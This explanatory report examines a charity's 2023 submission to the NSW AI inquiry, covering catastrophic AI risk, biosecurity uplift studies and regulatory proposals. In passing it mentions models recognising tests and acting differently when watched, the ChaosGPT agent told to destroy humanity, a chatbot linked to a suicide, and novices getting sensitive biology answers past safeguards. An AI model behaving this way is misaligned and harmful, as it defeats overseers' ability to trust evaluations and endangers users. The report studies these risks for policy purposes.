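# Good Ancestors' submission to the New South Wales parliamentary inquiry into artificial intelligence, 2023–2024

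## The inquiry and Good Ancestors in 2023

In October 2023 Good Ancestors Policy, a small Australian charity, sent a 24-page submission on artificial intelligence to the parliament of New South Wales, Australia's most populous state. The charity argued that a state government should prepare for catastrophic risks from AI, meaning harm on the scale of a pandemic or worse, up to human extinction. It listed steps the state could take alone and others that would need the Commonwealth (federal) government. The parliament received the submission, *Inquiry into Artificial Intelligence (AI) in New South Wales* (2023), on 18 October and published it as Submission No 18. The text names no author, so its claims are the organisation's rather than those of Greg Sadler, who led it.

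### The inquiry

The New South Wales Parliament has two houses. The party or coalition with a majority in the lower house forms the government. The upper house, the Legislative Council, reviews bills and scrutinises the government, much of it through committees. A committee inquiry can invite written submissions, call witnesses to public hearings, question officials and publish a report with recommendations. The government must respond to the report but may reject any recommendation, and a committee cannot make law or rewrite an agency's rules. A submission therefore has to persuade the members who write the report, and then the ministers who respond to it, before anything changes.

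Portfolio Committee No. 1 (Premier and Finance) referred the AI inquiry to itself on 27 June 2023, according to the terms of reference in the NSW Legislative Council's *Inquiry into artificial intelligence (AI) in New South Wales* (2023). The technology news site InnovationAus described the inquiry as a response to ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI had released in November 2022. ChatGPT probably explains the timing, but the idea of a state inquiry was older. On 21 October 2022, the government of the day welcomed an AI inquiry that a different committee, on law and safety, was to hold in 2023, according to Liberal Party NSW's *NSW Government welcomes Parliamentary AI Inquiry* (2022). Labor won the state election in March 2023, and the upper house committee took up the subject three months later.

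The terms of reference have fourteen items. Many concern work and services: earnings, job security, skills, customer service, and the effects of AI on disadvantaged people. Other items allowed Good Ancestors to raise its concerns. The committee asked about the risks AI presents to the state's community, government, economy and environment, and about AI's effect on democratic institutions. It also asked how well Commonwealth and state laws on AI worked, whether the state's own AI policy was effective, and what other jurisdictions were doing. No item mentions catastrophe or extinction, but "risks" is broad enough to cover them, and the last item allowed any related matter.

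The committee received Good Ancestors' submission on 18 October 2023, two days before submissions closed. It received 50 submissions and one supplementary submission. The Parliament of Australia's *Chapter 1*, the introduction to a later federal report, lists two state parliaments that have held AI inquiries, those of New South Wales and South Australia.

Jeremy Buckingham of the Legalise Cannabis Party chaired the committee, with Robert Borsak of the Shooters, Fishers and Farmers Party as deputy. Labor, the governing party, had three of the eight members (Sarah Kaine, Stephen Lawrence and Cameron Murphy), too few to decide the findings by itself. The Liberals had two (Jacqui Munro and Chris Rath), and Abigail Boyd of the Greens joined as a participating member for this inquiry. Murphy and Munro had replaced colleagues in August and September, after the committee had settled its terms.

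### What a state can regulate

Australia's Constitution, in force since 1901, lists the subjects on which the Commonwealth may legislate, including trade with other countries and between the states, corporations, telecommunications, quarantine and defence. The states keep general power over the rest, which in practice means most criminal law, police, public hospitals, schools, state elections and their own agencies. Both levels may legislate on many of the listed subjects, but a valid Commonwealth law prevails over a conflicting state law. AI is not on the list, so a federal AI law has to rest on another power, such as the one over corporations. New South Wales can decide which AI systems its agencies buy, create criminal offences and write rules for its own elections. It does not run the border or negotiate treaties. It can legislate about an AI product that a foreign company offers in the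 state, but a state on its own has little control over how that company builds the product overseas.

### The state's rules for its own AI

Most of what New South Wales had done on AI by 2023 concerned its own agencies. According to Digital NSW, the state government's digital office, the AI strategy and the AI ethics policy date from 2020 and the AI Assurance Framework from March 2022. The ethics policy set five mandatory principles: community benefit, fairness, privacy and security, transparency, and accountability. The framework turned these principles into questions that agencies had to answer about each AI project.

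The framework was released only weeks after the state's Ombudsman revealed that the revenue agency had unlawfully used an automated system to recover debts between 2016 and 2019, iTnews reported in *NSW gov AI projects to face new risk regime*. No human oversaw the process, and in some cases the system emptied the bank accounts of vulnerable people. The framework's drafters therefore had an example of a government process harming citizens because nobody was checking it.

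The agency answered the assessment's questions at every stage from inception to handover, and periodically once the system was running. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin noted that each assessment needed four separate "Responsible Officers", one each for the use of the AI's insights or decisions, the project's outcomes, the system's technical performance and the governance of its data. The agency identified the risks, chose measures to reduce them and rated the risk that remained. The assessment went to a review body if this residual risk was "midrange" or higher, if the budget was above $5 million, or if the project received money from the Digital Restart Fund, the state's $2.1 billion pool for digital projects. The reviewers could recommend changes but not impose them, and an agency that declined was supposed to write down its reasons.

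Agencies assessed their own projects below those thresholds, so a low-cost project that an agency rated as low risk could be completed without outside review. The NSW Department of Customer Service's *Answers to Questions on Notice* (2024), sent to the committee during the inquiry, confirmed that the framework had been mandatory since March 2022 and also covered smaller projects and systems already in operation. Agencies were responsible for applying it in those cases. Officials were still working to build AI assurance into the state's general process for technology projects, which they said would give the government a clearer view of how agencies used the framework.

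The framework's scope and its approach to risk are both relevant to what Good Ancestors went on to argue. It applied to government projects but not to private businesses, and iTnews reported an exemption for widely available commercial applications and for products that an agency did not customise. Read literally, that exemption, which predates ChatGPT, would have excused an agency from assessing an ordinary commercial chatbot used by its staff, however capable the underlying model. The framework located risk mainly in how an agency used a system. It did ask assessors to consider secondary and cumulative harms to people well beyond the end user, and Good Ancestors Policy commended the state for that. The charity also called the strategy, the state's AI advisory committee and the framework "laudable initiatives", but argued that a rating based on use missed the dangers of the systems themselves.

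### Good Ancestors Policy and Greg Sadler

The submission describes Good Ancestors as a charity "dedicated to reducing existential risk and improving the long-term future of humanity". An existential risk is one that threatens human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The group's name and work both reflect its concern for people not yet born.

Good Ancestors was a very small organisation. CivicGraph's *Good Ancestors Policy Ltd*, which draws on Australia's charity register, lists one full-time-equivalent employee and six volunteers for 2023. Revenue that year was $695,000 and spending was $146,000. Only $27,000 of the revenue came from donations, which may partly reflect tax law. According to Good Ancestors Policy's *Donation FAQs*, Australian law did not allow tax deductions for gifts to charities that tackle existential risks or protect future generations, a rule the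 group wanted to change. Its registered base is in Parkdale, a suburb of Melbourne, so New South Wales was receiving advice from a group in another state with a national agenda.

Good Ancestors grew out of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. Astral Codex Ten, a blog widely read in the movement, runs a grants programme that gave an early grant to a policy group around Nathan Ashby. According to Astral Codex Ten Scene Wiki's *Nathan Ashby*, an archive of the blog's text, the group was trying to amend a bill on a $4.5 billion disaster fund so that the money could also go towards longer-term risks. That project "turned into" Good Ancestors, according to the same archive's entry on the charity, Astral Codex Ten Scene Wiki's *Good Ancestors*. The programme later gave Sadler $65,000 to continue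 the work.

Good Ancestors' largest known grants came after the inquiry, so they cannot have paid for the 2023 submission. Open Philanthropy, an American funder with a programme on risks from advanced AI, recommended two grants totalling $582,000 over two years. Longterm Wiki's *Good Ancestors Policy* dates them to December 2024.

Sadler was the chief executive. His speaker biography for the EAGxAustralia conference session *Effective policy in Australia* (2023) also lists him as Secretary of Effective Altruism Australia. On the movement's online forum, where he writes as Greg S, he says he spent about 15 years in the Australian national security community, including time at the Prime Minister's Department and as a senior adviser to the Home Affairs Minister. A later Good Ancestors funding appeal also lists experience in counter-terrorism, cyber security, critical infrastructure and the COVID-19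 response. This background is unusual for an AI safety advocate. It is consistent with the submission's treatment of AI misuse as partly a problem for police and counter-terrorism agencies, but the text doesn't show which passages he wrote.

In his forum comments he also explained why the charity took part in parliamentary inquiries. He argued that governments have most of the power to bring about change in nearly every field that effective altruists care about. As a public servant he had been the target of campaigns by international charities such as Save the Children, and he thought they were extremely good at getting what they wanted. He wanted his own movement to organise the same way. The funding appeal describes the resulting method: look for a "policy window", adapt existing research to Australian conditions, brief officials privately, and build public pressure through allied groups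 and the media. By then about 80% of the charity's effort went to AI safety. It has also worked on pandemic prevention and charity law.

The inquiry was open and its terms included a question about risk, which gave Good Ancestors an opportunity to raise its concerns. Good Ancestors Policy's web page on the submission, *NSW AI Inquiry*, says the charity's main worry was that the prospect of economic growth could impair a government's judgement when the time came to regulate. The charity gave evidence to the committee only in writing. The hearing recorded in Good Ancestors Policy's *Commonwealth Senate Inquiry on Adopting AI* (2024) was part of a separate federal inquiry.

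### The debate in October 2023

ChatGPT was then almost a year old, and the debate about extreme risks from AI had quickly spread from specialists to the news. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. In May the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Leading researchers and the heads of the main AI companies signed it. Good Ancestors cited both documents to the committee.

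It also cited surveys, which are weaker support. In a 2022 poll of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, 48% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, but only about one in six of those contacted replied. An August 2023 poll by the firm Roy Morgan, published jointly with an advocacy group called the Campaign for AI Safety, found that 57% of Australians thought AI would create more problems than it solved, and that one in five saw a risk of human extinction within 20 years. The polls show that the worry was common among both experts and the public, but they are little evidence of whether it was correct.

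The Commonwealth was already taking comments on a discussion paper about AI regulation. The Australian Government's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* gives the consultation dates as 1 June to 4 August 2023. The consultation was listed as the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Supporting responsible AI*, and Good Ancestors later criticised it to the state committee.

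Good Ancestors had by then put its case to the Commonwealth directly. Good Ancestors Policy's *Safe and Responsible AI* summarises what it asked for:

- an acknowledgement that AI might pose catastrophic and existential risks;
- risk management that covered present harms such as misinformation and algorithmic bias, the worsening of those harms, and new dangers such as "rogue AIs";
- an active Australian part in international agreements;
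- money for AI safety research, an Australian laboratory to assess and build safe models, and more expertise inside government;
- a legal system that holds people accountable for harm caused by AI.

Good Ancestors repeated several of these requests in its state submission, adapting them to the state government's different powers. The charity also ran workshops to help members of the public write their own submissions. Sadler acted as a spokesperson for Australians for AI Safety, a group that sent an open letter to Ed Husic, the federal minister responsible.

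When the letter came out, Sadler, writing as Greg S, said it was hard to overstate how "backwards" the Australian government's leadership was on AI safety. He predicted that the country would be a sceptical voice in any international negotiation. Sadler was a campaigner, but the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, raised a similar concern. It told the same consultation that the proposed approach neither acknowledged nor addressed the new public safety risks from frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time.

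The submission reached the parliament two weeks before the first test of his prediction, an AI Safety Summit to which the British government had invited other countries. The summit was to start on 1 November 2023 and include sessions on the misuse of frontier AI, unpredictable jumps in its capabilities and loss of control over it. Good Ancestors told the committee that the summit might give the Commonwealth an opportunity to change course.

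## The risks the submission described in October 2023

Good Ancestors Policy sorted the dangers of AI into four kinds. A dual-use capability can be used for good or for serious harm, so the danger depends on who uses it. Toxic AI is a product with no legitimate use. Unpredictable AI is a useful product that can behave harmfully in ways its maker did not foresee. Autonomous AI does complex tasks without human intervention, and the charity called it rogue AI when it pursues dangerous goals. The charity's examples of toxic and unpredictable AI had already hurt people by 2023, but not on a catastrophic scale. The case for catastrophic risk rested on dual-use capabilities and rogue AI, where the evidence was more speculative.

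### Dual-use capability and terrorism

Good Ancestors reasoned that the risk of terrorism depends on both intent and capability. Programmes against violent extremism aim to reduce intent, while gun laws and controls on dangerous chemicals limit capability by keeping weapons from people who would use them. The charity argued that capability was rising because biotechnology was getting cheaper and easier and AI was spreading expert knowledge, so the risk would grow even if no more people wanted to do harm.

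The submission quoted Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, who estimated that a typical biotechnology advance from a leading laboratory takes five years to reach undergraduates and 12 to 13 years to reach high school students. It also quoted Brian Schmidt, vice-chancellor of the Australian National University, who said in December 2021 that mass-market equipment might let people create new diseases within five to ten years. Schmidt is an astronomer, and he was describing his "number one fear" rather than a measurement.

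An attacker needs knowledge, materials and practical laboratory skill. The argument combines these under "capability", but the charity's three main examples about AI mostly concerned knowledge.

One example was a classroom exercise in which non-scientist students at MIT tried to find out whether chatbots could help a non-expert cause a pandemic (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023, *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*). Within an hour, the chatbots had named four potential pandemic viruses and given general guidance on how a person might obtain one. Good Ancestors reported these results but didn't mention that there were only three small groups, that the students had already heard experts talk about biological risk, or that they could use search engines as well as chatbots. The exercise involved no laboratory work, and without a comparison group it can't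 show how much the chatbots added to an ordinary internet search.

Soice and colleagues considered their results alarming, but they also wrote that chatbots could not yet guide non-experts through reliably causing a pandemic, mainly because public knowledge about which viruses could cause one was limited. The charity didn't pass on this caveat. It also went beyond the exercise by telling the committee that AI was "on the cusp" of helping someone design and release a *novel* pathogen. The students had asked about known pathogens, and reproducing one of those is a different problem from inventing a new one.

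The second example came from chemistry. In March 2022 researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reported that they had redirected a drug-discovery model towards toxicity, and that in under six hours it had proposed 40,000 molecules, including known chemical weapons. Good Ancestors called the molecules "lethal", but the model only predicted that they would be toxic. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, points out that the researchers never made or tested any of them. *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* treats the work as a wake-up call, which seems fair, because it showed how easily someone could turn a useful tool to a harmful purpose. But it did not show that anyone could produce or use the resulting chemicals, which also cannot spread by infection as a virus can.

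The third was a forecast by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In July 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee that making biological weapons involved some knowledge that people could not find on Google or in textbooks. He said AI could already supply part of it. He saw a substantial risk that within two to three years, a period that ended in July 2026, AI would supply all the missing pieces, which would let many more people carry out large-scale attacks.

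### Biological risk by 2026

By early 2025 AI models were beating specialists on written tests. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. It remained unclear whether novices could use such answers to do laboratory work. Two controlled studies published in February 2026 addressed this by comparing novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet.

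In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people eight sets of biology problems to work on by computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had an expert score. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The sample was small, and a few participants found some of the questions posted online.

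The result in a real laboratory was much weaker. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, to work with or without AI. The participants spent eight weeks, without human guidance, on five tasks modelled on the steps for producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI finished the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The models' safety filters were off, so refusals are unlikely to explain the result. Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

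Only nine people finished, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The AI group did get further through the procedures. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an uncertainty range from 0.74, a slight hindrance, to 2.62. Together, the two studies suggest that AI gives a novice much of an expert's knowledge but far less of an expert's practical skill. This only partly supports the charity's claim about capability.

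Both studies used models from 2025. Newer models score higher on tests of knowledge, though recent gains have been uneven. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports that OpenAI's newest flagship model scored about 61% on a virology test on which experts averaged 21.6%. This was about three points more than the previous model scored, and SecureBio saw no distinct step change in biological ability. The score excludes questions the model refused, and the testers had switched off its biological filters, so the public would get less help than the score implies.

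Much of this evidence comes from a small group of connected researchers. Esvelt, whom the charity quoted on biotechnology, was also an author of the classroom study and was affiliated with SecureBio, whose staff later worked on the 2026 computer-based study. The charity's sources were therefore less independent of each other than they appear in its footnotes, though that is no reason to dismiss the results. The laboratory trial is especially useful here because its researchers registered their main measure in advance and then published a null result.

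The developers' own risk ratings are more worrying than the trial. In July 2025, two years after Amodei's testimony, OpenAI released an AI agent and chose to treat it as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card*. OpenAI applied stronger safeguards as a result, but the rating is not evidence that the agent had helped anyone make a weapon. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports the same biological and chemical rating for the models OpenAI launched in November 2026.

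Anthropic was more specific in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, judging that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. With some uncertainty, it placed the model below its next threshold, the ability to replace the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons. On these ratings, Amodei's timing was roughly right for known weapons, although the developers do not say that AI supplies every missing piece. The charity's claim about novel pathogens was premature. The companies are rating their own products, but the laboratory trial can't settle the matter either, because it tested models about a year older than Mythos 5.1.

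Access now depends on the user as well as the model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the public version of its newest model has biological safeguards and that organisations doing biomedical research must apply for a less restricted version. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could support biological weapons development. There were five such cases, and the physician Gounder (2026) stresses in *Anthropic report* that no law required the company to act. This is far from proof that the scientists intended to develop weapons. Still, the charity had concentrated on untrained people, and these scientists already had the practical skill that the novices in the trial lacked.

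### Elections

The charity's other dual-use concern was that deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) and AI-written disinformation would undermine elections. It cited a 2022 report by Europol, the European Union's police agency, which gave an expert estimate that as much as 90% of online content might be AI-generated by 2026. Europol's only reference for that estimate was Nina Schick's 2020 book *Deepfakes: The Coming Infocalypse*, so the forecast was made two years before ChatGPT and reached the committee third-hand. A few paragraphs after quoting the estimate, the charity dropped its qualifications and asked whether police could protect elections in an environment where 90% of content is AI-generated.

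The forecast was too loose to be a good basis for planning, and it is hard to score even in 2026. "Content" could mean pages, words, videos or what people look at, and the share could differ widely between them. The estimate also gave an upper figure and an earliest date, so a lower share in 2026 would not strictly refute it.

The charity wrote that AI-generated material would include an "overwhelming" amount meant to deceive. A high share of AI-generated material online would not prove this, because product descriptions and routine news summaries can fill the web without misleading voters. Better evidence came from the 2023 campaign over an Indigenous Voice to Parliament, a proposed advisory body that Australians rejected in a referendum that October. An unofficial opponent of the Voice ran Facebook advertisements with AI-generated images that viewers took to be of Indigenous Australians.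 This showed that campaigners would use the tools, but the charity offered no evidence that the images changed votes.

The submission also argued that public education would not be enough. It cited a 2019 survey by iProov, which sells face verification, in which almost 72% of British respondents had not heard of deepfakes. That figure was probably out of date by late 2023. More relevant evidence came from experiments suggesting that people who know about deepfakes may be no better at spotting them. If that holds, greater awareness does little to solve the problem.

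### Toxic AI

Good Ancestors' example of toxic AI was the "undress" app, which takes a photograph of a clothed person and returns a fake nude. People had already used such apps to make fake nudes of dozens of girls in Spain, causing a national scandal in September 2023. The charity compared these products to hand grenades and machine guns rather than kitchen knives, which are dangerous but useful. It used the category of toxic AI to answer people who opposed AI regulation in general, since few of them would defend an undress app.

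The definition of toxic AI works well for an app sold only for this purpose, but less well for a general image generator that can do the same thing. The generator also has legitimate uses, so by the charity's own definitions it is a dual-use problem, and a ban is no longer the simple answer. Toxic AI is the easiest part of the submission's case to accept, but it gives little support to the claims about catastrophe.

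### Unpredictable AI

As an example of unpredictable AI, the charity cited the death of a Belgian man who had been talking to a chatbot on an app called Chai, and told the committee that the chatbot had persuaded him to end his life. The source was a March 2023 article in the newspaper *La Libre*, in which his widow said he would still be alive without those conversations. One account can't establish the cause of a suicide, so "persuaded" and the later phrase "proven risks" were too strong. The charity's explanation, which it qualified with "presumably", was that the training data had included material on suicide and manipulation.

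A company had offered the public a chatbot without being able to predict what it would say to a vulnerable person, and a business or agency that bought such a system would know even less about it. Good Ancestors asked the committee to imagine a New South Wales government chatbot with the same result. The agency would be unable to explain why the chatbot acted as it did. Nobody would have decided that it should act that way, so there would be no decision for the state's accountability rules to apply to.

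The charity doubted that human oversight would solve this for long, and used chess as an example. A skilled player can usefully check the suggestions of a weak chess program. As the program improves, the player understands fewer of its moves and makes the result worse by overruling it. Nobody could supervise thousands of such games at once. The computer-based biology study similarly found that AI models working alone often scored higher than novices using them, which Zhang and colleagues attributed to the novices using the models poorly. The comparison is imperfect because novices are not skilled supervisors, but it suggests that adding a person does not automatically improve the outcome.

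Developers still have trouble predicting their models' behaviour. In September 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models whose aims conflict with their developer's, from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as limitations that models could possibly have stronger hidden abilities, and recognise tests more often, than the company believes. This is stronger evidence for the charity's category than the Chai case is, because it comes from a developer with every opportunity to study its own models.

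### Autonomous and rogue AI

The charity's example of a rogue AI was ChaosGPT, a stunt in which an anonymous user instructed the program AutoGPT to destroy humanity. AutoGPT, released in March 2023, let a language model pursue a goal through a series of steps without asking permission at each one. ChaosGPT achieved nothing beyond looking up nuclear weapons and posting hostile messages on Twitter, which shut down its account.

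Good Ancestors asked why ChaosGPT had failed. No regulation had protected the public, no police or security agency had intervened, and it was not clear that ChaosGPT had broken any Australian law. The charity concluded that ChaosGPT failed only because it could not handle complex information or carry out a sophisticated plan. AI was improving quickly, so these limitations would stop protecting the public, and there were no rules to replace them.

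The part about ability has held up well. Anthropic reports that its November 2026 model helped engineers complete software migrations that were otherwise infeasible, and that the model formalised the famously difficult proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI rates its newest models "Critical" for cybersecurity. This kind of work requires long, complicated plans, which ChaosGPT could not manage, so anyone who relied on AI agents being clumsy in 2023 can no longer do so.

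But the argument left out other barriers. A model may refuse a harmful instruction, and its developer may filter requests or block an account. In this case, Twitter blocked the account. Such measures are voluntary and sometimes fail, but they can stop people from using a capable model to cause chaos.

ChaosGPT was also a poor example of what the charity feared most, an AI that acquires dangerous goals nobody gave it. The submission says both that the user made the system destructive on purpose and that it developed "its own self-directed goals". But the user supplied the goals, so this was a case of misuse and is no evidence that an AI could acquire such goals on its own. Anthropic, a leading AI developer, now treats that possibility as a formal category of risk. In its August 2026 report, it argued at length that severe, pervasive misalignment was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed in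 its models, and it judged the risk to be low but not negligible.

### Expert and public opinion

The charity used surveys to show that these worries were not eccentric. The 2022 AI Impacts survey had 738 respondents. Few of the researchers contacted replied, so people who care about the subject may be over-represented. The median answer was 5%, lower than the headline figure of 48% suggests. In a larger AI Impacts survey in late 2023, between 38% and 51% of the 2,778 respondents, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad. The first result was therefore not a fluke of one small sample, though researchers who build AI systems have no proven skill at forecasting their effects on society.

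The Roy Morgan finding that one in five Australians saw a risk of extinction needs more caution, because the poll's co-publisher, the Campaign for AI Safety, advocates stopping the advancement of certain AI capabilities, according to its own *Submission* (2023) to the inquiry. Good Ancestors also cited American polling by Rethink Priorities, in which about one in five people thought AI could threaten humanity's existence. The similar results make it less likely that the Australian poll was badly off, but both polls measure how people see the risk rather than how large it is.

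Good Ancestors cited the surveys because it thought Commonwealth officials were dismissing the danger as too distant. It complained that Australia's Chief Scientist had called such risks hard to forecast and at least two or five years away. It also objected that CSIRO, the national science agency, had played them down as not "imminent". One federal adviser had told a public meeting that planning for them was like the Wright brothers writing rules for a Mars colony. The charity replied that the comparison implied a wait of about 150 years, which few experts would defend. Its disagreement with the Chief Scientist was narrower, because a government needs about two to five years to write and pass a law. OpenAI first treated a product as High capability in biology 21 months after the charity sent its submission.

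## What the submission asked of the state and the Commonwealth

Good Ancestors Policy wanted New South Wales to start by talking to the companies that make and deploy frontier models, and pressing them to make sure that nobody could use the models to cause serious harm or undermine elections. If the companies failed to regulate themselves, it said, the state should consider criminal bans and other strict rules. It also proposed conditions on developers, stricter government purchasing, and support for research and expertise, and asked the state to lobby the Commonwealth about imported DNA. The charity didn't explain which laws would put these proposals into effect, or whether a state had the power to pass them.

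### Criminal law and market rules

The broadest proposal was to make it a crime to create or use an AI that had dangerous dual-use capabilities and insufficient safeguards. A state can create such an offence. But the charity didn't define "dangerous" or "insufficient", and a criminal law has to make clear in advance what it prohibits. A ban on creating these models would also have applied to almost nobody, because the leading developers trained theirs overseas.

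A state has few ways to reach people in other countries. At a hearing on 8 March 2024, Stephen Lawrence, a Labor member of the committee, asked about criminals who might use AI from abroad to defraud Australians. José-Miguel Bello y Villarino, a legal researcher at the University of Sydney, replied that Australia was considering sanctions against such people, according to the transcript (NSW Parliament, 2024). The Commonwealth controls sanctions, which can stop people entering the country and help governments seize their assets.

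Good Ancestors proposed an official list of toxic products, such as undress apps. Only a few groups, including researchers and police, could use a listed product. New South Wales could make other uses a crime within its borders, though residents could still open a foreign website. The charity also asked the state to seek a nationally consistent approach, which would help with products that cross state borders.

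Good Ancestors wanted every AI-generated picture and video to carry a watermark, a marker showing that AI made it, and wanted a ban on products that did not add one. A national scheme would limit a state ban, because a business that can lawfully sell goods in one state can generally sell them in the others. It is less clear how the scheme applies to an online AI service. Even a valid state rule would do little to stop someone determined to deceive from using an image generator that adds no watermark.

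For elections, the charity proposed that a human should be accountable for AI-generated content. It also proposed that the state penalise the developers and deployers of any AI used to undermine a vote. In its summary of recommendations, the charity asked for "serious criminal offences", but in the body of the text it called for offences "tantamount to espionage or treason", crimes that can carry life imprisonment under federal law. The proposal set no standard of fault. Read literally, it would punish a developer that had taken every reasonable precaution if one customer misused its product in this way.

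New South Wales can make such rules for state elections but not for federal ones. The High Court has found that the Constitution implies a freedom of political communication, and it has struck down New South Wales electoral funding laws that burdened this freedom without enough justification. A narrow rule on labelling campaign material would be more likely to survive a constitutional challenge than treason-level penalties.

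### Conditions on developers

Good Ancestors wanted to keep new frontier models out of New South Wales until their developers had satisfied the government that unpredictable behaviour was "highly unlikely". Developers would have to provide evidence from interpretability, which is research into why a model produces the outputs it does. In practice, this would be a licensing system. A state could probably pass such a law if no federal law conflicted with it, but local businesses might lose access to tools that their competitors in Victoria could use.

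In the transcript of the 11 March hearing, NSW Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in New South Wales* (2024), two witnesses from RMIT University's Blockchain Innovation Hub gave the committee reasons to reject this kind of rule. Jason Potts said that a trained model is just an enormous matrix of numbers. He thought it pointless to require an explanation for a particular answer because the model's builders don't know the reason and "will never know". Aaron Lane called licensing "a terrible idea" and warned that established companies would lobby for tougher requirements to keep start-ups out.

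Edward Santow, a former federal Human Rights Commissioner, disagreed with Potts. He told the same hearing that investigators can learn the basis of an AI system's decision by testing it, even if they can't question it as they would a human witness. The national consumer regulator had done this in its case against the hotel-booking site Trivago, working out how the ranking system was going wrong. Santow also thought that a system nobody could hold to account was not ready for high-stakes decisions.

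Bello y Villarino compared AI to airport sniffer dogs. Travellers and customs officers need to know whether a dog is reliable, which testing can show, but they don't need to know what happened in its brain when it barked. On this view, Good Ancestors had asked for the wrong kind of evidence.

The comparison with a dog has become weaker since 2024, because an AI model may behave well only when it suspects a test, which a dog doesn't do. Anthropic has admitted that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. This makes good test results less reassuring and is a reason to look inside the model, as Good Ancestors wanted.

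But interpretability could not meet the charity's proposed test in 2026. Researchers can identify some of the concepts and steps that a model uses, so Potts's "never" was too strong, but they can't yet explain a model fully enough to rule out unexpected behaviour. A government that applied the condition strictly from 2023 would probably have kept every new frontier model out of the state, while one that applied it loosely would have approved models on evidence that fell short of the legal requirement.

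Good Ancestors' other condition was that developers remain legally liable for harm their AI causes. The charity worried that a developer could warn in the fine print that its AI might behave harmfully, and so pass the risk to the business that deployed it. That business would be technically unable to fix the fault, and commercial pressure might force it to use the product anyway. The charity asked the state to resist contracts that shifted the risk, and suggested a role for NSW Fair Trading, the state's consumer agency. It said a regulator might also bar manipulative chatbots from consumer products, even if the developer had disclosed the danger.

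New South Wales has more scope to act through consumer law. Bennett Moses, Kemp, Lee and colleagues (2023) noted in a University of New South Wales submission that the state applies the national consumer law as its own through its Fair Trading Act. The state can add to that law. Campaign for AI Safety's *Inquiry into Artificial Intelligence (AI) in NSW* (2023) pointed to an existing state rule on what businesses must disclose before a sale, and suggested that fair trading law might also provide for stronger AI liability.

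The Campaign also offered a more developed proposal, taken from the law firm Shine Lawyers. Courts would presume that an AI developer owed a duty to its users and to anyone else its product harmed. The presumption would cover only significant harm, and the developer could rebut it.

Liability suits the chatbot cases better than the catastrophic ones. A company that expects to pay for an injury has a reason to prevent it. But no company could pay for a pandemic, and it can lose only what it owns, however much damage it might cause. Given this limit, it was sensible for the charity to pair liability with other controls.

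Good Ancestors later repeated to the Commonwealth its argument that developers should bear the risks of their systems, because Australian deployers often can't manage them. It did so in a submission to a 2024 Treasury consultation, which it summarises in *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law*.

### Government purchasing and the second axis

New South Wales can decide what its own agencies buy without passing a new law. Good Ancestors wanted every government agreement for a frontier model to require progress on interpretability and to make the developer jointly liable for harm, including harm from misuse or rogue AI. It said the state should not do business with a developer that refused to accept liability.

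Good Ancestors also wanted agencies to consider, when assessing secondary harms under the AI Assurance Framework, the effect of giving a careless developer revenue and a better reputation. Under its proposal, agencies would favour companies that had committed money and computing power to long-term safety. The charity gave no method for comparing companies. One state's contracts are a small part of a global AI company's income, but the charity hoped that requirements from large customers would spread to the products that everyone else bought.

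Good Ancestors' main proposed change to the framework was a separate rating for the danger of an AI system itself, alongside the existing rating of how an agency used it. The new rating would cover dual-use capabilities, toxic products, unpredictable behaviour and autonomous or rogue AI.

The submission's example of a government chatbot that persuades a resident to end their life shows the difference. Suppose the chatbot answers questions about driver licences. An agency that assesses only this use would rate the risk as low, because the chatbot doesn't issue fines or decide who gets a benefit, and staff can correct a wrong answer about a form. No outside reviewer would then have to see the project unless its budget or source of funding triggered a review. But a distressed person could start talking to the chatbot about something other than licences.

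With the second axis, the assessor also asks whether the underlying model can do things outside its intended job, such as manipulate people, and whether the developer has shown that its behaviour is predictable. If the developer can't show this, the system gets a high rating even though the use is low-risk. The agency might then send the project for review, restrict the chatbot to approved answers or pass distressed users to a person.

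The charity didn't say how to combine the two ratings, and the result depends on the method. If each rating ran from 1 to 5, the chatbot might score 1 for use and 4 for the system. An assessor who takes the higher number would score the project 4 out of 5 and send it to review, while one who multiplies the numbers would get 4 out of 25, which looks safe. Taking the higher number fits the charity's argument better, because the charity was concerned that a harmless use can hide a dangerous system.

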